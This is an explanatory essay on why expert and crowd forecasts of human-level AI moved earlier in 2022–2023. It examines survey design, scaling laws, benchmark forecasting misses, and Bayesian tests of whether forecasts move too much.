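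Experts also disagreed about what the first results from LEAP meant when the Forecasting Research Institute published them in late 2025. Panelists had read descriptions of slow, moderate and rapid AI progress up to 2030. They were then asked what percentage of the panel would, at the end of 2030, choose each scenario as the best match for what had happened. The institute reported that the average expert gave the rapid scenario a 23% chance, although the question had not asked for a probability.

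Critics pointed out that the probability of a scenario can differ widely from the share of the panel expected to choose it. Suppose a panelist thinks rapid progress is 20% likely. She expects 90% of the panel to choose the rapid scenario if it happens and 15% to choose it if it does not. The average share she should expect is 0.2 × 90% + 0.8 × 15% = 30%, which is also her best answer under the institute's scoring rule, because the rule penalizes the square of the error. If she misread the question as asking how likely rapid progress is, she would answer 20%. The published results do not distinguish the two kinds of answer.

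The institute's researchers defended the design, arguing that people may still disagree in 2030 about which scenario came true, and that a vote by the panel at least gives a result to score the forecasts against. But they accepted the criticism of how they had reported the answers. The corrected version of *Introducing LEAP*, the institute's announcement of the panel, states that the average expert expects 23% of panelists to choose the rapid scenario.

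Critics also objected that even the slow scenario was ambitious. In it, AI can handle about half of the freelance software jobs that take an experienced person eight hours. Panelists had no option with less progress, which could have biased their answers toward faster progress. The researchers replied that "best matching" also covers slower outcomes, and that some panelists thought the slow scenario had already come true. Measuring how much the descriptions influenced the answers would require giving a random part of the panel a second version of the question.

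### How much of the thirteen years this explains

AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* used almost exactly the same questions as the 2016 survey, and Grace reports that the later surveys did too. Any bias from the wording was therefore present in both 2022 and 2023, and a constant bias cannot explain why the forecasts changed between those years.

The same holds for the two answer formats, as long as each had a similar share of respondents in both years. Random assignment kept the shares nearly equal in 2023, with 875 and 837 usable answers. Since the formats give dates 17 years apart, an imbalance of ten percentage points in one survey would have moved the combined date by less than two years. Comparing answers within one format avoids the issue. Among respondents given fixed probabilities, the average wait for HLMI, after trimming extreme answers, fell by 12.5 years between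 2022 and 2023 (confidence interval 7.6 to 17.4 years), compared with 13 years in the combined forecast.

In the same comparison, the average predicted wait until AI researchers are automated fell by almost 22 years, while the wait for truck drivers barely changed. If the 2023 sample had simply contained more people who were optimistic about AI in general, the date for truck drivers should have moved as well.

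Some evidence also comes from people who answered twice. The LEAP panelists who repeated the question about AI's impact raised their estimates on average, though neither the wording nor the group had changed. Zhang and colleagues recontacted participants in the 2016 survey and matched 49 of them. Under the original HLMI definition, their aggregate forecast moved from 2062 to 2076. A 14-year shift is not statistically significant in so small a group, so it is weak evidence that they changed their minds. The shift from 2022 to 2023 was about as large, but it is based on 461 answers in the first survey and 1,714 in the second.

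A change of wording may also have hidden a shift in the 2019 survey. The researchers whom Zhang and colleagues contacted for the first time gave 2060, almost the same as the 2058 that the team calculated for 2016. But the 2019 question required machines to do only 90% of economically relevant tasks better than the median paid human. Giving almost the same date for an easier milestone may mean that researchers had become more pessimistic.

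Measurable artifacts explain little of the thirteen-year shift in the forecast from 2060 to 2047. The new venues account for at most three months, and later corrections to the 2022 data account for one year. A different mix of regions could also contribute, but only about four years even in an implausibly extreme case. Most of the shift therefore seems to be a real change in researchers' answers between 2022 and 2023.

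There is no estimate of how much of the shift, if any, came from self-selection among the invited researchers or from a change in what respondents imagined when they read the question. The phrase "unaided machines" may have suggested something different to a researcher who had used ChatGPT for months than to one who had never seen it. To separate this change in interpretation from a change in expectations, the team would have needed to ask the same people in both years and record how they understood the question.

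## The view that the shifts are justified responses to surprising results

If most of the shift between 2022 and 2023 was a real change in researchers' answers, the simplest explanation is that they had learned something. On this view, the large language models that appeared between 2020 and 2023 produced results that were more likely if HLMI was near than if it was far off. How much those results should have changed anyone's forecast depends on what people could have predicted beforehand, and the models were unusually predictable in one respect.

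### What scaling laws predict

A language model is a neural network that learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a text. Researchers measure its error as a loss, which is the average of −ln p over all the tokens predicted, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. A scaling law is a fitted formula that predicts the loss from the size of the model, the amount of training text and the computation used.

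Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained models with between 768 and 1.5 billion parameters, which are the adjustable numbers inside a network. When the models had enough text and enough training, the loss followed a power law:

L(N) = (N_c / N)^α

L is the loss and N is the number of parameters. The team fitted the constant N_c and the exponent α to its measurements, getting about 8.8 × 10^13 and 0.076. α determines how fast the loss falls as models grow. The formula gives a loss of 2.38 for a model with 1 billion parameters and 1.99 for one with 10 billion. These losses correspond to typical probabilities of 9% and 14% for the correct next token. Every doubling of the parameters multiplies the loss by 2^(−0.076), or about 0.95.

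The 10-billion figure is an extrapolation, since no model in the study was that big. Such extrapolation made the laws useful, because a laboratory could estimate how well a large model would predict text before paying to train it.

Kaplan and colleagues found similar laws for training text and for computation, and used them to work out how to divide additional computation between a larger model and more text. With ten times as much computation, a developer should make the model about 5.5 times as large but use only 1.8 times as much text. According to the survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), this advice led to very large models such as OpenAI's GPT-3, which had 175 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens.

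Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues corrected the advice in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022). After training more than 400 models, they concluded that model size and the amount of training text should grow in equal proportion, so ten times the computation should be used to train a model about three times as large on about three times as much text. They traced part of the earlier error to the learning rate, which controls how much a network changes at each step. Kaplan and colleagues had lowered it on the same schedule in every run. A schedule planned for a long run makes the loss look too high for models trained on less text, which distorted the comparison between size and data.

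The new formula has a separate term for data:

L(N, D) = E + A / N^0.34 + B / D^0.28

D is the number of training tokens, and the fitted constants are E = 1.69, A = 406.4 and B = 410.7. E is the loss that even a perfect model would have, because nobody can fully predict what a writer will put next. The second term is the loss added because the model is finite, and the third is the loss added because the training text is finite.

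For DeepMind's Gopher, which has 280 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens, the formula gives 1.69 + 0.052 + 0.251 = 1.99. Most of the avoidable loss comes from the shortage of text. Hoffmann and colleagues then used about the same amount of computation to train Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. For Chinchilla, the formula gives 1.69 + 0.083 + 0.163 = 1.94, and it beat Gopher on nearly every test. Anyone extrapolating from the earlier advice had reason to be surprised, because developers could now build better models without using more computation.

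Fitting such laws takes more care than their simple form suggests. Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, looked for one in models of 4 to 34 million parameters. With only 4 training configurations at each size, they could see no law, and they needed 256 to get an accurate one. Even then, small errors compounded when they extrapolated.

### From prediction error to abilities

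Nobody can tell from a loss of 1.94 whether a model can add three-digit numbers. Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues (2022), in *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models*, collected examples of abilities that appeared abruptly as models grew. Versions of GPT-3 with fewer than 6 billion parameters got less than 1% of three-digit additions right. The version with 13 billion got 8% right, and the one with 175 billion got 80%. Kaplan's formula implies that the loss fell by only about 18% between those last two sizes.

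A language model's loss is an average over an enormous variety of text, very little of which is arithmetic. A model can therefore improve suddenly at addition while its loss falls smoothly. Ganguli and colleagues compare this to the weather, which is harder to predict for a single day than for a season.

Kaplan and colleagues cautioned in 2020 that smooth improvements in the loss "may hide seemingly qualitative changes in capability". *Eight Things to Know about Large Language Models* (2023) compares training a larger model to "buying a mystery box", because the laboratory can be confident of getting valuable new abilities but has little idea which ones.

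Researchers disagree about how unpredictable these jumps are. *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (2024) presents evidence that many of them are smooth S-shaped curves that look like jumps when researchers test only about five models of very different sizes. With many models in between, the researchers could predict GPT-4's performance on agent tasks from the results of models weaker than GPT-3.5.

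*Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) reexamined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found that performance improved smoothly and predictably as the model's loss fell on only 18 of them. On the others, performance either got worse, rose and then fell, jumped, varied erratically or showed no trend. Some tasks showed different patterns in two studies that differed in details such as the number of answer choices.

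These findings are compatible. Lourie, Cho and colleagues cite evidence that models with the same loss, trained on the same data, have the same abilities, even when nobody could have predicted which ones. Loss may well determine what a model can do, but forecasters can't use it to predict abilities until someone has measured how the two are related. In 2021 few people had done this for any difficult task, so forecasts could be far off.

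### What forecasters failed to predict

The clearest numbers come from a contest that the Berkeley professor Jacob Steinhardt commissioned in August 2021. Forecasters on the platform Hypermind predicted the best AI score on each of four benchmarks by the end of June in each of the next four years. The two most notable benchmarks were MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems, and MMLU, a set of exam questions.

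The forecasters expected the best system to score 12.7% on MATH by June 2022, but it reached 50.3%. They expected 57.1% on MMLU, but Chinchilla reached 67.6%, above even their 63.4% forecast for June 2023. In *AI forecasting two years in*, Steinhardt (2023) writes that both results fell in the far upper tail of the forecasters' distributions, and that he and the experts he had talked to had also underestimated progress.

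The forecasts for the other two benchmarks, which test image and video recognition, missed by only about four and two percentage points, and in opposite directions, so forecasters had underestimated language models rather than AI in general.

The surprise on MATH was greater because informed people had given reasons to expect slow progress. Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, including Steinhardt, introduced the benchmark in *Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset* (2021). They wrote that making Transformers, the type of network behind these models, larger was automatically solving most other text-based tasks, but not MATH. If the trends continued, they wrote, simply making models bigger would be impractical, and strong mathematical reasoning would probably need new algorithms.

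*Solving Quantitative Reasoning Problems with Language Models* (Lewkowycz, Andreassen and colleagues, 2022) reported the 50.3% score. Its model, Minerva, was a general language model trained further on technical text. Hendrycks and colleagues were arguably right that size alone would not be enough, but researchers easily found what else was needed, in about a year.

Two details make the forecasters' error less dramatic. The Minerva result came out on the day the contest's first round closed. If it had come out a day later, the best score on record at the close would have been about 7%, and the same forecasters would have looked slightly too optimistic. A participant who commented on Steinhardt's post also recalled that Hypermind had limited how wide a distribution people could enter, so some forecasts looked more certain than the forecasters were.

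In July 2022, soon after Minerva's surprising results, Steinhardt published forecasts for June 2023. That June, the best MATH score was 69.6%, at the 41st percentile of his distribution, and the best MMLU score was at the 66th percentile. Both were well within the range he expected, and the Metaculus crowd's forecasts were slightly better than his. People who had raised their forecasts sharply after 2022 were right to do so, at least on these two benchmarks.

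The Hypermind forecasters had not raised their forecasts enough. In the summer of 2022, their median forecast for the record MMLU score in June 2023 was 72.5%, although Steinhardt had pointed out that combining the methods of Minerva and Chinchilla would already give about 74%. GPT-4 set the record, with a score far outside their distribution. A version of GPT-4 with further training also set the record on MATH.

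No comparable test exists for ChatGPT, because no question in the contest depended on it. ChatGPT mattered more for how many people could try it than for any score.

### How little evidence a large shift needs

Forecasters' errors on benchmarks show that they had something to learn, but not that it justified moving the date of HLMI by thirteen years. A shift that large can require less evidence than it seems to, as a simple example shows.

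Suppose there are only two hypotheses. If the fast one is true, HLMI has the same chance of arriving every year, about 6.7%, which gives a median wait of 10 years. If the slow one is true, the yearly chance is about 1.1% and the median wait is 60 years. A forecaster who gives the fast hypothesis a weight w has this probability that HLMI has still not arrived after t years:

S(t) = w · 2^(−t/10) + (1 − w) · 2^(−t/60)

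Her overall median is the t at which S(t) equals one half. With a weight of 25% on the fast hypothesis, it is about 38 years:

0.25 × 0.072 + 0.75 × 0.645 = 0.018 + 0.484 ≈ 0.50

With a weight of 45%, it is about 24 years:

0.45 × 0.189 + 0.55 × 0.758 = 0.085 + 0.417 ≈ 0.50

These are roughly the waits in the 2022 and 2023 surveys. Raising the weight on the fast hypothesis from 25% to 45% changes its odds from 1:3 to 9:11, an increase by a factor of (9/11) ÷ (1/3) = 2.45. A result with a 50% chance of happening under the fast hypothesis and a 20% chance under the slow one has a likelihood ratio of 2.5, which would be enough if the fourteen months without HLMI were ignored. Because those months count slightly against the fast hypothesis, the required ratio is about 2.6.

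How far a given piece of evidence moves the median depends on where the forecaster starts. Each row of the table is the row above it updated by the same likelihood ratio, 2.45, ignoring the passage of time.

| Weight on the fast hypothesis | Median wait |
|---|---|
| 12% | 50 years |
| 25% | 38 years |
| 45% | 24 years |
| 67% | 16 years |

The evidence is equally strong at every step, but the median falls by about 11 years, then 14, then 8.

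This illustration doesn't reconstruct what respondents thought, but it resembles the 2023 survey curve in more than the median. With a weight of 45%, the combined curve reaches 20% in 2030 and 80% around 2112, compared with 2031 and 2110 in the survey. The illustration fits the 2022 survey less well, reaching 10% around 2027 instead of 2029.

Even a good fit would not show how individuals reason. The survey averages people's curves, so the same aggregate would result if 45% of respondents were certain of the fast hypothesis and 55% were certain of the slow one. The thirteen-year shift would then mean that a fifth of researchers had changed their minds completely and the rest had not changed theirs at all.

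The example also does not show that the shift was justified. It only answers the objection that a single year could not have brought enough evidence to move the date so far. If a modest amount of good evidence can move the median by more than a decade, a modest misjudgment of what the evidence means can move it as far.

### Why the date did not move before 2022

The main difficulty for this view is that the median date in the previous survey, which opened in June 2022, had moved only one year since 2016. Before that survey opened, Kaplan and colleagues had published their scaling laws in January 2020, GPT-3 had appeared the same year, and Chinchilla had followed in March 2022. If researchers change their forecasts in response to surprising results, these results should have caused a larger shift.

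Part of the puzzle comes from looking at forecast dates instead of waits. In the two-hypothesis example, the 45-year wait forecast in 2016 implies a weight of about 17% on the fast hypothesis. Six years without HLMI would reduce that weight to 13% and lengthen the wait to 49 years, so in 2022 a forecaster who had learned nothing else should have given a date around 2071. Her wait was 38 years instead, so she must have seen other evidence with a likelihood ratio of about 2.3. By this calculation, she learned almost as much while her date stayed the same as she did when it later shifted by thirteen years.

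That calculation assumes that the chance of reaching HLMI is the same each year. Someone who sees HLMI as a project with a known amount of work left would expect the date to stay the same without news. Even on the favorable assumption of constant chances, researchers learned only as much in six years as they did in the following fourteen months. Over those six years, their date for the full automation of labor also moved 28 years later, which is hard to explain as a reaction to encouraging results.

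One reply is that most researchers were not paying attention. They can publish papers on machine learning without having an opinion on when machines will do everything, and few respondents had thought much about it. Metaculus users, who had chosen to forecast the subject, had already made about two thirds of their long shift by the end of April 2022.

Even skilled forecasters could miss a major result for a while. In a 2022 tournament that Steinhardt discusses, superforecasters at first gave only a 5% chance that the best MATH score in 2024 would exceed 55%, around the time Minerva reached 50%. He suspects the AI experts in the tournament may have done better simply because they had heard of Minerva in time.

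But inattention cannot be the whole answer, because it is hard to believe that many people who published at the main machine learning conferences in 2021 had not heard of GPT-3. More plausibly, they knew about it and doubted that it mattered. A steadily falling loss is evidence for early HLMI only if a low loss brings useful abilities, and in 2021 there were good reasons to doubt that it would. Hendrycks and colleagues, who knew the scaling results well, had found a kind of reasoning at which larger models were barely better. A researcher who shared their view could accept every scaling law and still treat those laws as almost no evidence about whether HLMI would come early.

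This reply is also consistent with the timing of the results. Minerva appeared on June 30, more than two weeks after the 2022 survey opened, so the earliest respondents had not seen it. GPT-4 came the following spring. The results that should have weakened the doubt therefore arrived mostly between the two surveys. This reply is the most convincing one, though it is stronger for mathematics than for physical work, which HLMI also requires and about which these results provided little evidence.

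A third reply is that trying a chatbot can be informative even for someone who has already read its test scores. Ganguli and colleagues argue that because people can ask a language model anything, whole areas of ability may stay unknown, even to its developers, until somebody happens to enter the right input. When a researcher tried ChatGPT on problems from her own work, she was running a test that no benchmark had covered, so the result was new evidence.

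If this view is right, researchers who had used GPT-3 extensively before the summer of 2022 should have changed their forecast dates less in 2023 than those who had not. The surveys did not include a question about prior use of GPT-3.

### Evidence about timing and mere coincidence in time

All of these replies explain a shift that followed certain results, but other events also preceded the 2023 survey. Besides ChatGPT, GPT-4 and their competitors, Grace and colleagues mention two widely signed open letters on AI safety and the first moves toward regulation in the United States, Britain and the European Union. A researcher might have brought her date forward because her colleagues had, or because newspapers were covering the subject heavily. ChatGPT's fame is hardly evidence about when HLMI will arrive for someone who already knows what ChatGPT can do.

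A survey team could separate these causes by giving a random half of its respondents a summary of recent results before asking for a date. It could also ask respondents how likely they had considered those results a year earlier. AI Impacts randomized the format of its questions but not the information respondents had, so no survey experiment isolates the cause of the shift.

Forecasts changed most for writing and research, where the new models had improved most visibly, which is some indirect evidence that experts were responding to results. According to AI Impacts, the expected wait for an AI-written novel on the *New York Times* bestseller list fell by more than half, which moved the expected date to around 2030. The date for automating the work of AI researchers also moved far more than the date for truck drivers. But newspapers also wrote far more about chatbots than about trucks, so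 experts may have been reacting to the coverage instead.

Most of the 2023 respondents also said that progress in their own area had been faster in the second half of their time working in it than in the first. This suggests they had seen a change in work they knew well, although they could have said the same in any year of steady acceleration.

Respondents do not seem to have come to believe that scaling alone drives progress. Grace and colleagues asked them, for each of five inputs, how much slower progress would have been over the past decade with only half as much of it. By their estimates, cheaper computing mattered most and researcher effort and better algorithms least, but the estimates were fairly even. The team suspected from the number of extreme answers that some people had misunderstood the question. Whatever respondents learned between the surveys was probably broader than a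 formula relating computation to loss.

### Whether progress has since left its trend

If the shift of 2023 was a response to faster progress than expected, later data can help to show whether progress really was speeding up. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) compares four measures of ability:

- Epoch AI's own general index of capabilities
- METR's time horizon, the length of software task, in human working time, that an AI completes half of the time
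- an index that combines several mathematics benchmarks
- an index based on WeirdML, a set of unusual machine learning problems

The researchers fitted eight kinds of curve to each measure, from a straight line to a hyperbola that rises to infinity on a definite date. They used the logarithm of the time horizon, so a straight line for that measure means exponential growth. They fitted each curve to the data up to a certain point, checked its predictions against the next six months of data, then added another observation and repeated the test. Testing on later data keeps a flexible curve from scoring well just because it fits past data closely.

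On three of the four measures, progress had clearly sped up compared with a single straight line from 2023 onward. Two lines described the data best, one for ordinary models and one for reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer. The reasoning models, which companies began to release in 2024, started from a higher level and improved two to three times as fast. Several accelerating curves fitted about as well on individual measures, so Epoch AI could not determine a precise rate of growth.

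WeirdML showed no acceleration. It gives a model five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, a setup that developers have not focused on in training. Also, only about a year of the data came from before the reasoning models, so a real change could have gone undetected.

A forecaster who extended the 2023 trend in a straight line would therefore have underestimated progress in mathematics and programming from 2024 on, and had good reason to bring her dates forward. But several prominent forecasters moved their dates later during 2025, while the faster trend was under way. Those changes may also have been justified, because whether a result is surprising depends on what the forecaster expected, and some of them had expected even faster progress.

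The acceleration's implications for HLMI are less clear. Computers can check answers in mathematics and programming, which makes both subjects well suited to the training methods behind reasoning models. Epoch AI warns that progress may not have sped up where answers are harder to check. Forecasters who expect the gains to spread to such work, and eventually to physical work, should treat them as strong evidence for an early date, while those who don't should hardly change their forecasts.

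AI progress continued to surprise people in 2026. Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) reviews forecasts its author made in mid-January. By early March, the forecast for METR's time horizon already looked clearly too low. The author had also predicted that no AI would get a paper into a top mathematics journal that year, and later, amid a rush of news about AI proving obscure theorems, concluded that this forecast had failed too. On checking, the author found the case more ambiguous than it had seemed from the news.

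## The view that forecasts move too much, and how to test it

Surprising results can explain why forecasters brought their dates forward in 2022 and 2023. Such results explain less well why the Metaculus median for general AI has moved later and then back again since early 2025. Perhaps forecasters give too much weight to the latest release. An impressive release would then bring their dates forward and a disappointing one would move them later, so the forecast would change a lot even though nobody had learned much.

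A reversal alone does not prove that forecasts move too much. Evidence can point one way in spring and the other way in autumn, and a forecaster who weighs both correctly will reverse too. Proving the claim requires evidence that people overweight news of this kind, and some measure of how much movement is too much.

### Weak and strong evidence

Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler (2024), in *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals*, studied how people react to evidence of different strengths. They recruited 500 people online and told them about two decks of cards, one green and one purple. In the main version, the decks had mirror-image proportions, so if 60% of the green deck's cards were diamonds, 40% of the purple deck's were. A computer picked a deck at random and showed one card from it, and the participant gave the probability that the card came from each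 deck. Here, seeing a diamond should raise the probability of green from 50% to 60%.

The researchers used 16 strengths of evidence, from decks that hardly differed to decks with 95% of one suit. The decks had 337 or 1,665 cards, which made exact mental arithmetic difficult. Accurate answers improved a participant's chance of a $100 bonus.

Nearly everyone moved in the right direction, but by the wrong amount. The team measured the strength of evidence, S, as the natural logarithm of the likelihood ratio, ignoring its sign. On average, participants reacted as if the strength were

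0.88 × S^0.76

When 52% of a deck's cards are diamonds, drawing a diamond should move the probability to 52%, but the formula gives 53.2%. When 90% are diamonds, it gives 83% instead of 90%. Participants treated the weakest evidence as more than twice as strong as it was, and the strongest as about two thirds as strong. They switched from overreacting to underreacting at a likelihood ratio of about 1.8.

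The proposed explanation is that people usually know which way a piece of evidence points but have only a rough idea of its strength, so they tend to overestimate the strength of weak evidence and underestimate that of strong evidence. In line with this, the error was larger among participants who scored lower on a short reasoning test, and it shrank with practice. A second study with 500 new participants found the same pattern when the green deck had a starting probability of a quarter or a third.

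Card decks are an artificial case, so the researchers also tested 500 basketball fans. Each fan learned a team's actual chance of winning at some point in a game, then heard whether the next shot went in and gave a new probability. A basket changes the chance of winning only a little in the first quarter and much more near the end. Compared with a calculator based on past games, fans reacted about 1.6 times as strongly as they should have in the first quarter and less than two thirds as strongly in the fourth.

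For someone forecasting HLMI decades ahead, most new AI models are like a basket in the first quarter, slightly encouraging or discouraging by an amount that is hard to judge. If the experiments carry over, forecasters will overreact to routine releases and are likely to underreact to a very informative result. In the two-hypothesis example, a single result with a likelihood ratio of about 2.5 was enough to shift the forecast by thirteen years. That ratio is above the point where overreaction gave way to underreaction in both experiments, which was about 1.2 for basketball and higher for the cards. So if one such result had caused the shift between 2022 and 2023, the experiments would suggest that the shift was too small. If the shift was the sum of many reactions to minor releases, it could well have been too large.

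Participants in the card experiment also reacted less to three cards than to one card carrying the same total evidence. The same tendency in forecasters would dampen their response to a run of releases. When participants could pay to see cards, they bought too many from the less informative decks and too few from the more informative ones. In the most informative case, 81% bought fewer than the best number.

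Other research gives mixed support to the view that forecasts move too much. Fan, Liang and Peng (2022), in *The Inference-Forecast Gap in Belief Updating*, found that people underreacted when they inferred a hidden fact, but overreacted when they used the same information to revise a forecast of a future outcome. Predicting when HLMI will arrive is the second kind of task. However, *Biases in Belief Updating Within and Across Domains* presents a model in which people who overlook several features of the evidence at once need not show the usual pattern of overreacting to weak evidence and underreacting to strong evidence. Forecasters could overlook many features of a new AI system, including its price, its training and how its makers tested it. It can even be unclear whether a new system should move a forecast earlier or later, for instance when it is much cheaper than its predecessor but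 hardly better.

None of these participants was forecasting AI, and few had as much practice as a professional forecaster. Forecasters' own records would be better evidence if we could recognize overreaction in them without knowing what the right forecast was.

### Why a Bayesian cannot expect to change her mind in a particular direction

Suppose the first forecaster in the Bayes' rule example, who starts at 20% for HLMI by 2035, is still waiting for the new system's result. She gives success a probability of 60% if HLMI is coming by then and 20% if it is not, so her overall probability of success is

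0.2 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.28

If the system succeeds, her probability for HLMI by 2035 will rise to 0.12 / 0.28 = 42.9%. If it fails, her probability will fall to 0.08 / 0.72 = 11.1%. Before she knows the result, she can work out the average of the two, weighted by how likely each is:

0.28 × 42.9% + 0.72 × 11.1% = 20%

This equals her starting forecast, and it would with any other numbers. The probability of a result multiplied by the probability of HLMI given that result is the probability that both happen. Exactly one of the possible results must occur, so these joint probabilities add up to the total probability of HLMI by 2035, which is her present forecast.

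A sequence is a martingale if its expected next value equals its present value. It makes sense for forecasts to have this property, because someone who expects, on average, to be at 30% next month already has a reason to be at 30% today. The forecasts can still change a lot or reverse, as long as the forecaster could not have predicted the changes.

### Why movement should reduce uncertainty

Augenblick and Rabin (2021), in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, and Rational Updating*, built a test on this property. They compare two quantities. Belief movement is the sum of the squared changes in a probability. Uncertainty is p(1 − p), which is 0.25 when p is 50% and zero when p is 0% or 100%. For a single change from p to q:

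movement = (q − p)²

uncertainty reduction = p(1 − p) − q(1 − q)

Excess movement is the first minus the second. Multiplying everything out makes the q² terms cancel, and the rest simplifies to

excess movement = (2p − 1)(p − q)

When the forecaster holds the probability p, the first factor is a fixed number. The second is the coming change with its sign reversed, and its expected value is zero for a Bayesian because her probabilities form a martingale. The expected excess movement is therefore zero for one change, and so is the sum over any number of changes.

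In the example, her movement will be 0.0522 if the system succeeds and 0.0079 if it fails, so her expected movement is 0.0203. Her uncertainty is 0.16 now and is expected to be 0.1397 afterward, so the expected fall is also 0.0203.

A Bayesian may change her mind a great deal, but on average she must become correspondingly more certain. Her uncertainty is zero once the question resolves, so her expected movement over the life of the question equals her initial uncertainty, p(1 − p), however the evidence arrives. A researcher can check this without knowing what the evidence was or what she should have concluded from it.

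### A path that looks like overreaction

Suppose a forecaster's probability for AGI by 2030 goes from 10% to 35%, back to 20% and then up to 45%.

| Change | Movement | Change in uncertainty | Excess movement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% to 35% | 0.0625 | +0.1375 | +0.200 |
| 35% to 20% | 0.0225 | −0.0675 | −0.045 |
| 20% to 45% | 0.0625 | +0.0875 | +0.150 |
| Total | 0.1475 | +0.1575 | +0.305 |

She has changed her mind three times. Her movement is 0.1475 and her uncertainty has risen by 0.1575 since she began, so her excess movement is the sum, 0.305.

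The reversal accounts for little of this excess. Going straight from 10% to 45% would have produced an excess of 0.28, so the detour through 35% and 20% added only 0.025. The fall to 20% even lowered the total, because it took her closer to certainty. From below 50%, every rise adds to the measure and every fall subtracts from it, while from above 50% the signs are reversed. The measure therefore detects a tendency to return toward 50%, the point of greatest uncertainty.

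A single path of forecasts cannot show that a forecaster moves too much, because a Bayesian's excess movement is zero only on average. Someone who watches two tosses of a fair coin and tracks the probability of two heads starts at 25%. If the tosses come up heads and then tails, her probability rises to 50% and then falls to 0%. Her movement is 0.3125, above the expected 0.1875, even though every one of her probabilities is correct. If the first toss is tails, her movement is only 0.0625.

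We can also calculate how unusual the forecaster's path is. A Bayesian at 10% can move to 35% next with a probability of at most 10/35, because a higher probability would raise her expected next forecast above 10%. By the same reasoning, the fall from 35% to 20% has a probability of at most 65/80, and the rise from 20% to 45% has a probability of at most 20/45. Multiplying these shows that at most about one in ten perfectly rational forecasters would follow this path.

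Augenblick and Rabin calculated how much movement is needed to reject a single path at the usual 5% level. For someone who starts at 10%, the threshold is 1.64, which would take 27 swings of 25 percentage points each. The movement of the forecaster above would total at most 0.45, even after the question resolved.

Luck averages out over many independent paths, so if several hundred unrelated questions had an average excess near 0.305, chance would no longer be a plausible explanation. As a rule of thumb, Augenblick and Rabin recommend the ordinary statistical test of an average only when the total movement in the data is at least 3. About 21 paths like this one would reach that.

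Even a clear finding of excess movement would not show whether forecasters were giving too much weight to new evidence, such as the latest AI release, or too little to earlier evidence, an error called base-rate neglect. In one set of simulations, overweighting each new piece of evidence by 15% produced 16% too much movement, while underweighting the previous probability by only 5% produced 14% too much.

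### What the test finds in real forecasts

Augenblick and Rabin applied the test to a forecasting study that ran from 2011 to 2014. Its 3,408 volunteers, recruited largely through scientific and professional societies, research centers and alumni associations, gave 593,218 probabilities for 291 geopolitical events. The forecasts' movement exceeded their uncertainty reduction by 20%.

Carelessly reported numbers could also produce excess movement, but the errors would have to be implausibly large, with a standard deviation of about 13 percentage points for a probability of 50%. The excess appears to be a personal habit, since forecasters who showed a lot of it in the first half of a year tended to show a lot in the second half. The correlation between the two halves was 0.23 across all forecasters and 0.71 among those who made more forecasts than average.

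This is the closest existing evidence on the charge against AI forecasters, because it comes from people who revised probability forecasts about world events as news came in. Still, an excess of 20% is moderate and does not suggest that most of the movement was noise. The study also paid people for taking part rather than for accuracy.

Markets did better overall. On Betfair, a large British betting exchange, the probabilities implied by the odds on 286,257 sporting events moved 4.6% too much, or 1.2% excluding very small bets. The computer forecasts on Fangraphs, a baseball statistics site, moved about 7% too little.

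But total movement can match total uncertainty reduction even when forecasts move too much at some times and too little at others. In a 2023 version of their paper, Augenblick and colleagues divided games in five sports into 24 periods and compared movement with uncertainty reduction in each. The odds moved too much early in a game, when little depends on a single play, and too little late in the game. The switch came when a typical change in probability was about 12 percentage points.

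The team found the same pattern in options on the S&P 500 stock index between 1996 and 2018. An option is in effect a bet on where the index will be on a fixed date, so its price implies a probability. These probabilities moved too much until about ten trading days before the date, and too little after that. Option prices also reflect how much investors dislike risk. Augenblick and Lazarus (2023), in *A New Test of Excess Movement in Asset Prices*, allowed for this and still found more movement than any plausible risk aversion could explain. The excess was related to measures of overreaction, but not to changes in the price of risk.

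In both markets, the excess movement appeared while the outcome was still far off. The outcome is always far off in forecasts of HLMI, which makes it more believable that they move too much as well. But in the markets, "far off" meant early in a game or a few months before an option expired, and nobody has measured excess movement over decades.

### Why the test does not fit published AI timelines

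Most published AI timelines are median years, and a Bayesian's median need not be a martingale. In the two-hypothesis example, the forecaster with a weight of 45% on the fast hypothesis (median wait 10 years) and 55% on the slow one (60 years) had a median of 24 years. Now suppose that a decisive experiment will tell her tomorrow which hypothesis is true. Her expected median after the experiment is

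0.45 × 10 + 0.55 × 60 = 37.5 years

She can therefore expect her median to shift, on average, to a date more than thirteen years later, without any error in her reasoning. Her probability of HLMI within 24 years is 50% today and will be either 81% or 24% tomorrow, but its expected value is still 50%.

Using average dates would not solve the problem, even though they form a martingale. Augenblick and Rabin prove that any sequence of expected values, however volatile, can be highly likely for some Bayesian. Probabilities must stay between 0% and 100%, which limits how far they can reasonably move. Dates have no such limits, so a tester would also need to know how uncertain the forecaster was about the date.

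Forecast dates can be roughly converted to probabilities when a platform publishes several points of the curve. Linear interpolation between the published Metaculus dates puts the probability of general AI by the end of 2030 at a little over 50% in early 2025, about 36% that October and about 50% in the latest reading. These changes give a movement of roughly 0.05, with almost no change in uncertainty. A Bayesian at 36% can later return to 50% up to 72% of the time, so the reversal is quite ordinary as a change in probability, even though it looks dramatic in years.

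AGI also has not arrived, and the deadlines in most of these questions have not passed. The test can still be used, because the equality between expected movement and expected uncertainty reduction holds for unfinished paths too, but the result is harder to interpret. Suppose many forecasters began at 10% when the evidence already justified 40%, and then interpreted all later news correctly. Their probabilities would tend to rise toward 50%, and the test would show excess movement because they started too low, not because they overreacted. And if forecasters publish a new number only when they have changed their minds, the equality is guaranteed only for paths that include the final outcome.

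Because each survey wave asks different people, chance differences between the groups would also count as movement. Random errors with a standard deviation of five percentage points would add an average of 0.005 of excess movement to each change. The AI Impacts surveys also provide very few changes. The whole thirteen-year shift in the forecast date for HLMI counts as only one change in the probability of HLMI by 2047, from about 35% to 50%.

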